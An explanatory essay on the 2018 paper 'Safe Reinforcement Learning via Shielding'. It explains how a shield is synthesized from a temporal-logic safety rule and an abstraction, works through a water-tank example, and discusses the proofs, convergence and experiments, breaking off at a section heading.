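# "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" (Alshiekh et al., AAAI 2018): how the shield is built, how it affects learning, and what its guarantee assumes

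## Background: the problem, the paper and the ideas it uses

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which Mohammed Alshiekh and five colleagues presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018, adds a shield to this process. A shield is a finite-state system that its designers compute before training starts and that lets only safe actions reach the agent's environment. The approach comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, so it starts from an exact written rule about what must never happen and uses the reward for all other goals.

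### Learning by trial and error

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set $S$ of states with one initial state, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ and pays the reward $r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. What happens next depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected return, where the return is

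$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and a single reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

The agent starts without knowing $P$ or $R$, so it has to take an action in a state to find out what the action does there. This does little harm in a simulator, but a real car would have to hit walls to learn about them this way.

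A large negative reward for crashing discourages crashes but doesn't rule them out. The agent receives the penalty only after it crashes, so it must have at least one accident, and usually many, to learn from it. The penalty is also just one term in the sum above, so if the risk is small enough or the shortcut valuable enough, the policy with the highest expected return takes the risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues, includes a small demonstration in which a drone has to deliver a package across a grid of buildings. Wind pushes the drone off course with 5% probability, and the agent loses reward when the drone collides. Without a shield, the agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

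To avoid every bad state from the first step, an agent therefore needs knowledge it did not get from experience. Alshiekh and colleagues take this point from earlier surveys of the field. Researchers had often supplied this knowledge through a human teacher, who suggested safe actions or adjusted the reward by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the shield as such a teacher, except that it intervenes only when necessary and does not need to change the reward.

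### Rules about time

For a machine to enforce a rule, someone has to write the rule down exactly. The paper uses linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It takes ordinary true-or-false statements about a single moment and adds operators that speak about the order of moments. The two that matter most here are $G$, "always", and $X$, "at the next step". (There are also $F$, "eventually", and $U$, "until".) A short example from the paper is

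$$G(r \lor Xg),$$

which one reads aloud as "always, either $r$ holds now or $g$ holds at the next step". Suppose that $r$ is false at step 0 and $g$ is false at step 1. Then the sequence has broken the rule, and nothing that happens from step 2 onward can mend it.

A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and can't be repaired by anything that happens later. A liveness property is a rule that can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of steps. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) gives the usual informal definitions, that safety means something bad never happens and liveness means good things happen eventually. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety property, while "the drone eventually arrives" is a liveness property because the drone might still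 arrive however long it has been flying. With a deadline, as in "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", the rule becomes a safety property, because it has been violated once 30 minutes pass without an arrival.

Shields in the 2018 paper enforce only safety properties, not liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shield synthesis* why liveness fits badly. A shield should interfere as late as possible, but with no deadline it could always wait longer, so it would never interfere. A drone that hovers in place until its battery dies may satisfy "never hit a building", so if the battery matters, the specification needs a rule about it.

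Some safety properties concern one moment at a time and others need memory. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road:

1. Both roads must never have green at once.
2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, both must have red.
3. Green must not pass from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red.

A table of allowed and forbidden outputs is enough to check rules 1 and 2, which are called invariants. Rule 3 needs more than a table, because whether "farm road green" is acceptable depends on which light was green a moment ago.

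An automaton holds this memory. It is a finite set of states joined by arrows, and at each step it reads one symbol and follows the matching arrow. The automaton for the traffic light needs only three ordinary states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state, which it enters when the lights break a rule. Specification automata generally have this form, and a known procedure translates any safety rule in linear temporal logic into one. They can also express rules that are useful in practice but are not invariants. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a widely used survey defines safe exploration as never visiting an undesirable state, which covers only invariants, whereas their rules can include "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds".

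An automaton detects a violation when it occurs, which is often too late to prevent it. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff must brake well before it reaches the edge. Preventing a violation therefore requires working backward from the error to the last safe choice, which can be done by solving a two-player game. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses what happens next from the outcomes allowed by the abstraction, a coarse model of the world. The system wins if it never enters the error state, whatever the environment does.

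Treating the world as an opponent doesn't assume that it is hostile. It covers every possible course of events without requiring their probabilities. However, a very rare event then counts as much as a common one, and the 2025 review acknowledges that this view may be overly conservative.

### Two predecessors from 2015

Bloem and colleagues first proposed shields for hardware. Engineers can try to prove that a finished chip design obeys its specification, or they can generate a correct design from a complete specification, but neither approach scales to large designs. Bloem and colleagues instead left the design unchanged and attached a small component, the shield, to its output to enforce a few critical rules. The combined system must always obey the rules (correctness), and the shield must change the design's output only when necessary and as little as possible (minimum interference).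 Without the second requirement, a shield could satisfy all three rules above by replacing the traffic controller's output with a permanent red light.

Their construction assumes that the design is nearly right. When a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may deviate from the design's output for at most $k$ steps in a row. If another error occurs during that recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small. This scheme suits an exploring agent poorly, because such an agent makes unsafe choices all the time. The 2018 shield drops the step limit and the fail-safe mode and checks each action as it comes. It also adds a model of the environment, which the hardware shield did not use, because a steering command alone does not determine where a car will go. And since a learner, unlike a chip, changes in response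 to its experience, Alshiekh and colleagues had to ask what reward an overruled action should earn and whether learning still converges.

The other predecessor, by Wen and colleagues, already included a learner. They first solve a game to obtain a permissive strategy, which leaves the system several winning moves where several exist, and then let a reinforcement learner find the best behaviour among those moves. For a safety rule there is a *maximally* permissive strategy, which contains every winning strategy, so in principle confining the learner to it rules out no safe behaviour. With liveness requirements such a strategy may not exist, and they measured how much reward this can lose. On a 3-by-3 grid, a robot had to avoid another robot and also keep returning to one of two cells, with no time limit. The best discounted reward under the permissive strategy for this rule was 5.74. When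 they instead set a limit of about 20 moves between visits, which makes it a safety rule, the reward rose to 9.86, but learning time rose from 10 seconds to 276.

The approach scales badly. In their collision-avoidance example, the game contains every combination of the two robots' positions. Computing the strategy on a laptop took 0.1 seconds for a 3-by-3 grid and 300 seconds for a 10-by-10 grid, where the resulting game had 19,440 states and the learner needed 15.6 million iterations. Alshiekh and colleagues also object that the method does not work with function approximation, which almost all large applications of reinforcement learning depend on. Function approximation means estimating the value of actions with a neural network or similar formula instead of a table with an entry for every state.

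"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" separates enforcing safety from learning. The shield needs a model only of what bears on safety, so the computation needed to build it does not grow with the rest of the state space, and the learner can be a deep neural network that the shield's designers never inspect. The learner also maximizes its expected return in the environment it actually meets, whereas the learner of Wen and colleagues maximizes its reward against a worst-case opponent. Only the shield assumes the worst case. This seems more sensible, since few people want a car that plans its whole route as if every other driver were hostile.

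### The definition and the two versions

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal-logic safety specification during both learning and execution. This definition is strict because it allows no violations, even during training. It is also narrow, because harms left out of the specification do not count as unsafe.

The paper exists in two versions. In the longer one, a preprint from August 2017, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The AAAI version keeps only the post-posed shield.

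| | Preprint (August 2017) | AAAI version (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of shield | Preemptive and post-posed | Post-posed |
| Detailed correctness proof | For the preemptive shield | For the post-posed shield |
| Rules in the 9-by-9 grid world | No crashes; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | No crashes |
| Video-game experiment | Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | A Pacman-like maze |
| Concluding claim about learning | Shielded agents do at least as well, and in most cases better | Shielded agents improve in every scenario |

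The last row matters because the shield in Seaquest enforced its rules but did not change the learner's performance. Replacing Seaquest with Pacman therefore removed the experiment that conflicted with the stronger claim.

### How far the paper was a first

People often treat the 2018 paper as the founding work on shielded reinforcement learning, which is fair with some qualifications. At the same conference, Fulton and Platzer (2018) presented a closely related, independently developed method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. Their method starts with a controller that a theorem prover has verified as safe, using differential equations to model the physics. The learner may take only the actions the proof covers, unless the observed world departs from the equations. In a simulation of one car following another, they trained learners for 100,000 steps. The policy from ordinary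 Q-learning (a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state) crashed from 10,492 of roughly 12,850 starting positions, while the policy from the restricted learner crashed from none. Fulton and Platzer call their method the first approach toward provably safe reinforcement learning and do not cite the shielding preprint. Wen and colleagues had made a similar claim to be first in 2015, for learning under temporal-logic rules.

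The 2025 review dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018, yet it credits the 2017 journal article *Shield synthesis*, which shares four authors with the AAAI paper, with introducing shields for reinforcement learning. That article does contain the preemptive shield, but a human operator planning drone missions chooses from the list of safe actions, and Könighofer and colleagues mention learning algorithms only as a direction for future research. It also appeared online on 25 September 2017, after the preprint, so the credit for applying shields to learners seems to belong to the preprint. The review also places shields within supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions of a lower-level one.

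*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists both AAAI papers among the existing methods of "formally constrained reinforcement learning". To that family, Alshiekh and colleagues contributed a general method for building a shield from a safety rule and a coarse model. The shield works with many kinds of learners.

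## How a shield is computed from a specification and a model

Both versions of the paper explain the construction using the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Once a second, a controller opens or closes the inflow valve. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way not known beforehand. Saving energy is therefore left to the learner, and the shield is computed without considering the heater.

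### The specification automaton and the abstraction

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rules for the tank as one formula in linear temporal logic:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \land G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \to XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \to XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open}\big)
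\end{aligned}
$$

The first line keeps the level within bounds. Under the second line, if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now, for a total of three seconds. The third line applies the same rule to opening.

The specification automaton for this formula has six ordinary states, which record how long the valve has had its present setting.

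| State | Valve | Actions that obey the rule, with the next state |
|---|---|---|
| $q_a$ | closed for three seconds or more | close → $q_a$, open → $q_b$ |
| $q_b$ | open for one second | open → $q_c$ |
| $q_c$ | open for two seconds | open → $q_d$ |
| $q_d$ | open for three seconds or more | open → $q_d$, close → $q_e$ |
| $q_e$ | closed for one second | close → $q_f$ |
| $q_f$ | closed for two seconds | close → $q_a$ |

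Any other action leads to the error state, and so does any level below 1 litre or above 99. (This makes the automaton slightly stricter than the formula, which would tolerate half a litre.)

The abstraction is a second automaton that reads the same actions and labels, which here are water levels. By definition, nothing the real environment can do may take the abstraction into its own error state, though the abstraction may also allow behaviour that the environment never shows. For the tank, it has 100 ordinary states, one for each one-litre band. With the valve open, the level may stay in its band or rise by one or two bands. With the valve closed, it may stay or fall by one band. A jump from 50 litres to 20 would take the abstraction into its error state.

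The abstraction contains no probabilities. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) use the same tank in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* and add probabilities for the real tank. When the valve is open, the inflow is 1 or 2 litres with equal chance. The outflow is 0 or 1 litre with equal chance, whether the valve is open or closed. They also count the level in whole litres. The calculations below do the same to simplify the arithmetic, so levels 1 to 99 are allowed and 0 and 100 are violations.

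### The safety game

The next step combines the two automata into one game. Its states are the pairs in $Q \times Q_M$, where $Q$ is the set of states of the specification automaton and $Q_M$ that of the abstraction, and each action and label updates both halves of the pair. The tank has $6 \times 100 = 600$ pairs of ordinary states, and two more states bring the total to the 602 that the paper reports. One stands for all the pairs in which only the specification automaton has reached its error state. The other, the paradise state, stands for all the pairs in which the abstraction has reached its error state.

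The system must keep the game in the safe set

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)),$$

where $F$ and $F_M$ are the ordinary states of the two automata. In words, a game state is safe if the specification automaton is not in its error state or if the abstraction is in its error state.

The second half of this definition lets the system win when the model turns out to be wrong. This is needed because the environment player may pick any label, including ones that no real tank could produce. If a jump from 50 litres to 0 counted as a loss for the system, the environment could make a similar jump from any state, and no state would be safe. For the same reason, the paper assumes that the abstraction rejects an impossible sequence as early as possible. Otherwise the environment player could break the rule along a path that the abstraction rejects only later.

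Bloem and colleagues had taken a similar approach in their hardware shield, which could behave arbitrarily once the design violated a property they had assumed it would satisfy. Alechina and Logan, who teach the tank example in their lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, call the rule a "debatable choice". Their doubt is reasonable, because if the "impossible" does happen, the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as safe.

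The paper is unclear about whether the environment or the system moves first. In its definition of the game, the environment chooses a label and then the system chooses an action, and its formula for the shield follows that order. But in its drawing of a small part of the tank's game, the action "close" with a level between 2 and 3 litres leads from the 3-litre state to the 2-litre state, so the label must be the level *after* the action. The text agrees with the drawing, since it requires an action to be safe whatever the next observation is. If the formula were combined with the drawing, the shield would receive the tank's response before the action, which is impossible for a real shield. In the example below, as in the drawing, the system picks an action and then the environment picks the new level. Waga and colleagues and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also use this order.

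### Finding the winning region

The winning region $W$ is the set of game states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm that finds it works backward from the error:

1. Start with a set of dangerous states that contains only the error state.
2. Add every state in which each of the system's actions could lead, for some label, to a dangerous state.
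3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The states outside the set form the winning region.

In symbols, one starts from $W_0 = F^g$ and computes

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{there is an } a \in A \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \text{ for all } l \in L \,\},$$

where $A$ is the set of actions, $L$ the set of labels and $\delta$ the function that gives the next game state. The computation stops when $W_{i+1} = W_i$. This has to happen eventually because the game is finite and the sets only shrink. Such a stopping point is known as a fixpoint.

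In the tank example, the first round of step 2 adds six states. In $q_e$ and $q_f$ the valve must stay closed, so with 1 litre left the tank could run dry within a second. In $q_b$ and $q_c$ it must stay open, so from 98 or 99 litres the tank could overflow within a second. The second round adds three more: $q_e$ at 2 litres, which could become $q_f$ at 1 litre, and $q_b$ at 96 and 97 litres, which could become $q_c$ at 98 or 99. The third round adds none. Only nine states are dangerous, consistent with the paper's remark that most of the game's states are winning but a few are not.

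A state can be in the winning region even though one of its actions is unsafe. At 3 litres in $q_d$, closing the valve could lead to $q_e$ at 2 litres, which is dangerous, but leaving it open is fine. The two thresholds in the paper come from this kind of reasoning:

- **Opening.** The valve must then stay open for three seconds, and each second can add 2 litres. From 93 litres the level can go to 95, 97 and 99, after which the valve may close. From 94 it can go to 96, 98 and 100, and the tank overflows.
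- **Closing.** The valve must then stay closed for three seconds, and each second can remove 1 litre. From 4 litres the level can go to 3, 2 and 1, after which the valve may open. From 3 it can go to 2, 1 and 0, and the tank runs dry.

The full set of safe actions in the winning region is as follows.

| Valve | "Open" is safe | "Close" is safe |
|---|---|---|
| closed for three seconds or more ($q_a$) | at 93 litres or less | at 2 litres or more |
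| open for three seconds or more ($q_d$) | at 97 litres or less | at 4 litres or more |
| open for one or two seconds ($q_b$, $q_c$) | always | never |
| closed for one or two seconds ($q_e$, $q_f$) | never | always |

In the table, a valve that has been closed for a while may stay closed at 3 or 2 litres and does not have to open until the level falls to 1. An open valve may close only once the level reaches 4 litres. The paper summarizes the lower threshold less exactly, as a rule that when the level becomes too low, the valve opens until the level reaches 4 litres.

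With the probabilities that Waga and colleagues use, a tank that starts to fill at 94 litres overflows only if the inflow is 2 and the outflow is 0 in each of the three seconds. The chance of that is $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64, but the shield still blocks the action.

Sometimes the winning region is empty, and then no shield exists. This would happen if the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds. Opening it could then add 100 litres, so opening would never be safe, but the tank would run dry if the valve never opened. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirements in such cases if possible.

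Bloem and colleagues note that the time needed to solve the game is linear in the number of states plus the number of transitions. However, the game itself can be huge. Alechina and Logan point out that the size of the specification automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, growing like $2^{2^n}$ for a formula of length $n$. The tank example is far from this worst case. Its formula needs only six states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed its shield in less than a second.

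### Preemptive and post-posed shields

Everything up to this point is the same for both kinds of shield, and only the last step differs. The preprint's preemptive shield outputs the set of all actions that are certain to stay in the winning region:

$$\lambda(g) = \{\, a \in A : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \text{ for all } l \in L \,\}.$$

The agent picks an action from this set, which contains only "open" at 3 litres in $q_d$. The shield then reads the action and the new label and moves to its next state.

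The post-posed shield receives the agent's choice $a$ and outputs a single action:

$$\lambda(g,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(g,l,a) \in W \text{ for all } l \in L, \\ a' & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is a safe action that the designers have fixed in advance for the state $g$. It doesn't matter for safety which safe action they pick. The tank has only two actions, so the substitute is always the other one. Where there are more, the agent can supply an action ranking instead of a single choice. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and uses its own substitute only if every action in the ranking is unsafe. (What reward an agent should get for an action that the shield replaced is a question about learning, and safety does not depend on the answer.)

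Here is how a post-posed shield might handle ten seconds with an agent that makes poor choices. The tank holds 5 litres and the valve has been open for a long time.

1. The agent closes the valve. This is safe at 5 litres, and the level falls to 4.
2. The agent tries to open it again. The valve has been closed for only one second, so the shield keeps it closed, and the level falls to 3.
3. The agent keeps it closed, and the level falls to 2.
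4. The agent keeps it closed once more. This is still safe, and the level falls to 1.
5. The agent tries to keep it closed. The tank could now run dry, so the shield opens the valve, and the level rises to 2.
6. For the next two seconds the valve has to stay open whatever the agent chooses, and the level rises to 3.
7. The agent tries to close it at 3 litres. The shield keeps it open, and will do so until the level reaches 4.

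Suppose that the level reaches 4 at the ninth second. The agent can then close the valve at the tenth.

After each replacement, the shield updates its state with the action it executed, not the one the agent proposed. Otherwise, its record of how long the valve had been closed would be wrong after the second step above.

Both shields implement the same strategy. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, states the classical result behind this: if a safety game has a maximally permissive winning strategy, that strategy is unique and memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current state of the game. The tank's shield can be memoryless because the game state already includes the valve's recent history. The preemptive shield outputs exactly the actions that this strategy allows, and the post-posed shield checks the agent's action against them. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) concludes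 that the two are the same from the point of view of synthesis. Its own post-posed shield answers an unsafe action with all the permitted alternatives, whereas the 2018 version gives one fixed substitute.

### The proof of correctness

A correct shield must ensure that the sequence of labels and actions always satisfies the specification, and it must always leave at least one action available. The proof that the shield meets both conditions proceeds step by step.

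The shield never leaves the winning region. It starts there, since otherwise no shield exists. By definition, every state in the region has at least one safe action, meaning one that leads back into the region whatever label comes next. The preemptive shield can therefore always offer the agent a safe action, and the post-posed shield can always replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Either way, only a safe action reaches the environment, so the next state is also in the region.

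Every state in the winning region belongs to the safe set $F^g$, so the specification automaton can be in its error state there only if the abstraction is also in its error state. The abstraction enters its error state only after the environment does something the abstraction rules out. A real environment that fits the abstraction never does this, so the specification automaton never reaches its error state.

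The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds for a trained network, an agent that acts at random, and even an agent that tries to violate the specification. The guarantee depends instead on whether the abstraction correctly describes the environment.

### The proof of minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove separately that their shield blocks no more than it must. If the shield blocks an action $a$ after some history of labels and actions, the proof constructs a second environment, $M'$, that is consistent with this history and with the abstraction. Each state of $M'$ pairs a state of the abstraction with a label. After every action, $M'$ takes one of the next steps that the abstraction allows, each with equal probability, so every finite sequence of labels that the abstraction permits has positive probability.

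Since the shield blocked $a$, the environment player can force a violation after $a$, whatever the system does next. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps, and each of these steps has a positive probability in $M'$. So once the agent has taken $a$ in $M'$, every policy carries some risk of a violation. The history fits $M'$ as well as it fits the real environment, so a shield that guarantees safety in every environment consistent with the abstraction must block $a$.

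In the tank example, the shield blocks closing the valve at 3 litres. While the valve is closed in $M'$, the level each second either stays the same or falls by a litre, with probability 1/2 each. If the controller then obeys the three-second rule, the tank runs dry with probability 1/8. Opening the valve early to save the tank breaks the rule, so no later choice brings the risk of a violation to zero. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, $M'$ has three equally likely changes in level each second, and the tank overflows with probability 1/27.

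Alechina and Logan describe minimal interference as excluding an action only if it "must lead to an unsafe state", which is somewhat stronger than what the proof shows. The shield blocks closing the valve at 3 litres, for example, because doing so causes harm in one case out of eight.

The property is also relative to the abstraction. If the outflow of a particular tank never exceeds half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres is safe, because at least 1.5 litres remain after three seconds. A shield computed from the original abstraction still blocks this action, because another tank that fits the same abstraction could run dry. A shield computed from an abstraction with half-litre bands and the lower outflow would allow it, but that abstraction would have twice as many levels.

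## How a shield changes exploration and learning

The reward for a replaced action affects how fast the agent learns and what it ends up doing, but not safety. This applies only to a post-posed shield, because a preemptive shield never replaces an action.

### Credit for a replaced action

Suppose the tank holds 3 litres, the valve has been open for a while, and the agent tries to close it. The shield keeps the valve open, and the environment returns a reward $r_{t+1}$ for the step. The agent uses this reward to update its estimate for "open", the action that the environment executed. It also has to record a reward for "close", which it chose but never tried. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for this reward.

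One option is to punish "close" by recording a negative reward $r'_{t+1}$ for it. The agent then learns not to close the valve at this level, and the tank never runs dry while it learns. The other option is to record $r_{t+1}$ for "close" as well. "Close" and "open" then look equally good at 3 litres, which is accurate in a sense because they have the same effect while the shield is on.

The shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the agent is punished for unsafe choices. An agent that earned the ordinary reward for "close" has no reason to avoid it, and its final policy may well rely on the shield to replace it. Punishment discourages unsafe choices, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that some may still be part of the final policy. For example, the agent may have tried some of them too rarely to learn about them. A badly chosen punishment can even make unsafe actions attractive.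 If every ordinary step earns a reward of −1 and the punishment is only −0.5, an unsafe action seems better to the agent than the safe action that replaces it.

### Ranked actions

An action ranking lets the agent influence what replaces an unsafe choice and learn more from each step. If the agent submits $k$ actions and all of them are unsafe, it can make $k+1$ updates at once, one for each ranked action and one for the substitute. In the preprint's grid worlds, Alshiekh and colleagues report at least two updates per unsafe choice with a single action and up to four with a ranking of three.

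The robot in those grid worlds has only four moves, so ranking three also fixes the fourth's place, and the shield never has to choose among unranked moves. The robot therefore always makes its highest-ranked safe move, just as it would with a preemptive shield. This is easy to arrange in general with Q-learning, which keeps a value for every action. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program executes the allowed action with the highest value, which amounts to ranking all of them.

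### Why learning still converges

In the paper's convergence argument, the shield is part of the environment. Together they form a product MDP, whose states are pairs $(s,g)$ of an environment state and a shield state. When the agent chooses $a$, the shield executes $b = \lambda(g,a)$, which may differ from $a$. The environment then moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s,b,s')$ and gives reward $R(s,b,s')$, and the shield moves to $g' = \delta(g,l',b)$, where $l'$ is the label of $s'$. For a preemptive shield, the product MDP instead omits the unsafe actions from each state. Both constructions give an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield.

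One of the argument's two conditions is that when the agent's ranking contains no safe action, the shield must pick the replacement from a probability distribution that doesn't change over time. The distribution may depend on the ranking and on the states of the environment and the shield. A substitute fixed in advance meets this condition, but a shield that keeps changing during training, like the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, does not, at least until it stops changing.

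The other condition is that the learner sees the shield's state. For example, a learner that sees only the water level might choose "close" at 50 litres. If the valve opened a second ago, the shield keeps it open and the level may rise. If the valve has been open for three seconds, the shield lets it close and the level may fall. The same action at the same water level has different effects depending on the past, so this learner's problem is no longer an MDP.

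Alshiekh and colleagues seem to contradict this in the preprint, where they write that a post-posed shield also works for an agent that has finished learning, and that such an agent sees only the environment's state and "does not even need to know that it is shielded". This is true of safety but not, in general, of convergence. For convergence, the same paper assumes that the learner receives the shield's state as well as the environment's.

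The preprint gives an exception. If the rule is an invariant and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction, the environment's state already contains all the information in the shield's state. This can be true of "no crashes" in a grid world, but not of the three-second rule for the valve. The AAAI version cuts this explanation but keeps its conclusion, that the learner can do without the shield's state "in such a case", so a reader can't tell which case that is.

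Convergence in the product MDP means finding the best policy that the shield allows, which is not necessarily the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves when the two coincide. Its safety filter resembles a post-posed shield, but is defined on the real environment instead of an abstraction. The filter is called perfect if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. With a perfect filter, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. This holds because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one, so the best policy under the filter performs exactly as well as the best safe policy.

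A shield computed from a coarse abstraction usually isn't perfect in this sense, because it can block harmless actions, as in the tank with the lower outflow. The learner then still converges, but the policy it learns may get less reward than the best safe policy.

### Policy-gradient learners

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, object that shielded learners can miss the optimum even with perfect safety information. Their objection concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy $\pi$ directly so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. For each action tried, the update follows the gradient of

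$$\Psi \,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\Psi$ measures the return. This is correct if the agent draws its actions from $\pi$. With a shield, however, the actions often come from a different policy $\pi^+$, while the update still uses $\pi$.

Suppose $\pi$ gives an unsafe action probability 0.5 and two safe actions 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent redraws until the shield accepts, or if a mask removes the unsafe action, the probabilities under the shielded policy $\pi^+$ are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues point out that learning about one policy while following another requires the followed policy to try every action the other might take. Here $\pi^+$ doesn't meet that requirement, because it never takes the unsafe action that $\pi$ takes half the time.

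This can go wrong even in a task that ends after one step. Suppose the two safe actions have rewards of −12 and −10. Since both rewards are negative, the update makes each action less likely when the agent tries it. The unsafe action never reaches the environment, so it gains the probability that the safe actions lose, and its probability under $\pi$ grows toward 1. The safe actions settle where probability times reward is equal for both. The agent then takes the −12 action about 45% of the time and the −10 action about 55%, when it should always take the −10 action.

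Many algorithms reduce this error as a side effect of subtracting an estimate of the average return in the state, which makes $\Psi$ measure how much better or worse than average an action was. If the estimate were exact for the shielded policy, the updates based on $\pi$ and on $\pi^+$ would agree on average. Estimates are inexact, especially early in training, so experiments are needed to determine how much the error harms learning in practice.

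Yang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by using $\log \pi^+$ in the update. They compared their method with a learner behind an ordinary rejecting shield in three game-like tasks, with five random seeds and 600,000 training steps each. With perfect sensors, their learner received 4.8% more reward. The mismatch may explain only part of this fairly small gap, because their method also adds a separate penalty for unsafe policies.

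The original argument still covers a learner that records its experience under the action it chose in the product MDP. Tabular Q-learning qualifies because it can learn the best policy while following another one. A policy-gradient learner qualifies if it draws an action from $\pi$, lets a post-posed shield replace it, and records the reward under the action it drew. The replacement is then part of the drawn action's effect. A learner with a mask qualifies if it uses the masked probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4 both to draw the action and to compute the update. The argument does not cover learners that draw from one distribution and update as if they had drawn from the other. It also does not guarantee that deep Q-networks converge, because they estimate the values with a neural network and have no general convergence guarantee even without a shield.

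### The experiments in the paper

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in six tasks across the two versions. In the grid worlds, a robot has to visit coloured regions in a given order. In the driving task, a car drives around a block. In the Pacman-like maze, the agent must visit every field without meeting a ghost.

| Task | Learner | Shield | Synthesis time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid (both versions) | Q-learning with a table | three ranked actions, with penalty | 2 s in the preprint | learned faster than without a shield |
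| 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle (both) | Q-learning with a table | one or three ranked actions, with or without penalty | 0.6 s in the preprint | only three ranked actions without penalty found the best path |
| Car (both) | deep Q-network | one action, no penalty | 2 s | learned faster and never crashed; the unshielded car still crashed at the end |
| Water tank (both) | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | one action, no penalty | under 1 s | all learners found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
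| Seaquest (preprint) | deep Q-network | post-posed | not given | rules never broken, performance unchanged |
| Pacman-like maze (AAAI) | approximate Q-learning | one action, no penalty | under 7 s | cleared the maze from the first episode |

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited to curves of reward per episode. Neither version of the paper states how many runs each curve represents or how much the runs varied, and neither counts the unshielded agents' violations. The curves also don't separate safety from skill, because crashing lowers the reward. An unshielded agent that finds good routes still scores lower if it sometimes hits a wall. The tank experiment gives a clearer comparison because the shielded and unshielded agents learn the same policy and differ only in how quickly they learn it.

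In the preprint's 9-by-9 grid experiment, an unshielded agent with a larger penalty for violations did not reach the maximum reward that the other agents reached. This result is consistent with the view that a large penalty is a poor substitute for a shield.

The result in the 15-by-9 grid is harder to interpret. Agents that submitted only one action, and agents that were penalized for replaced actions, learned a worse path. The benefit of submitting three ranked actions makes sense, since the robot then always takes its highest-ranked safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain why the penalty led to a worse path, and chance is hard to rule out without the number of runs.

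The null result on Seaquest is less surprising, because the shield didn't help with most of the game, which consists of collecting divers and avoiding or destroying other objects. The agent learned from screen images, and the shield only made it surface before the oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board.

In 2019, Carl Hildebrandt reproduced the car experiment from Alshiekh et al. for a machine-learning course at the University of Virginia. His slides show his curve beside the original but include no numbers, and he did not attempt the other tasks.

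### Later comparisons

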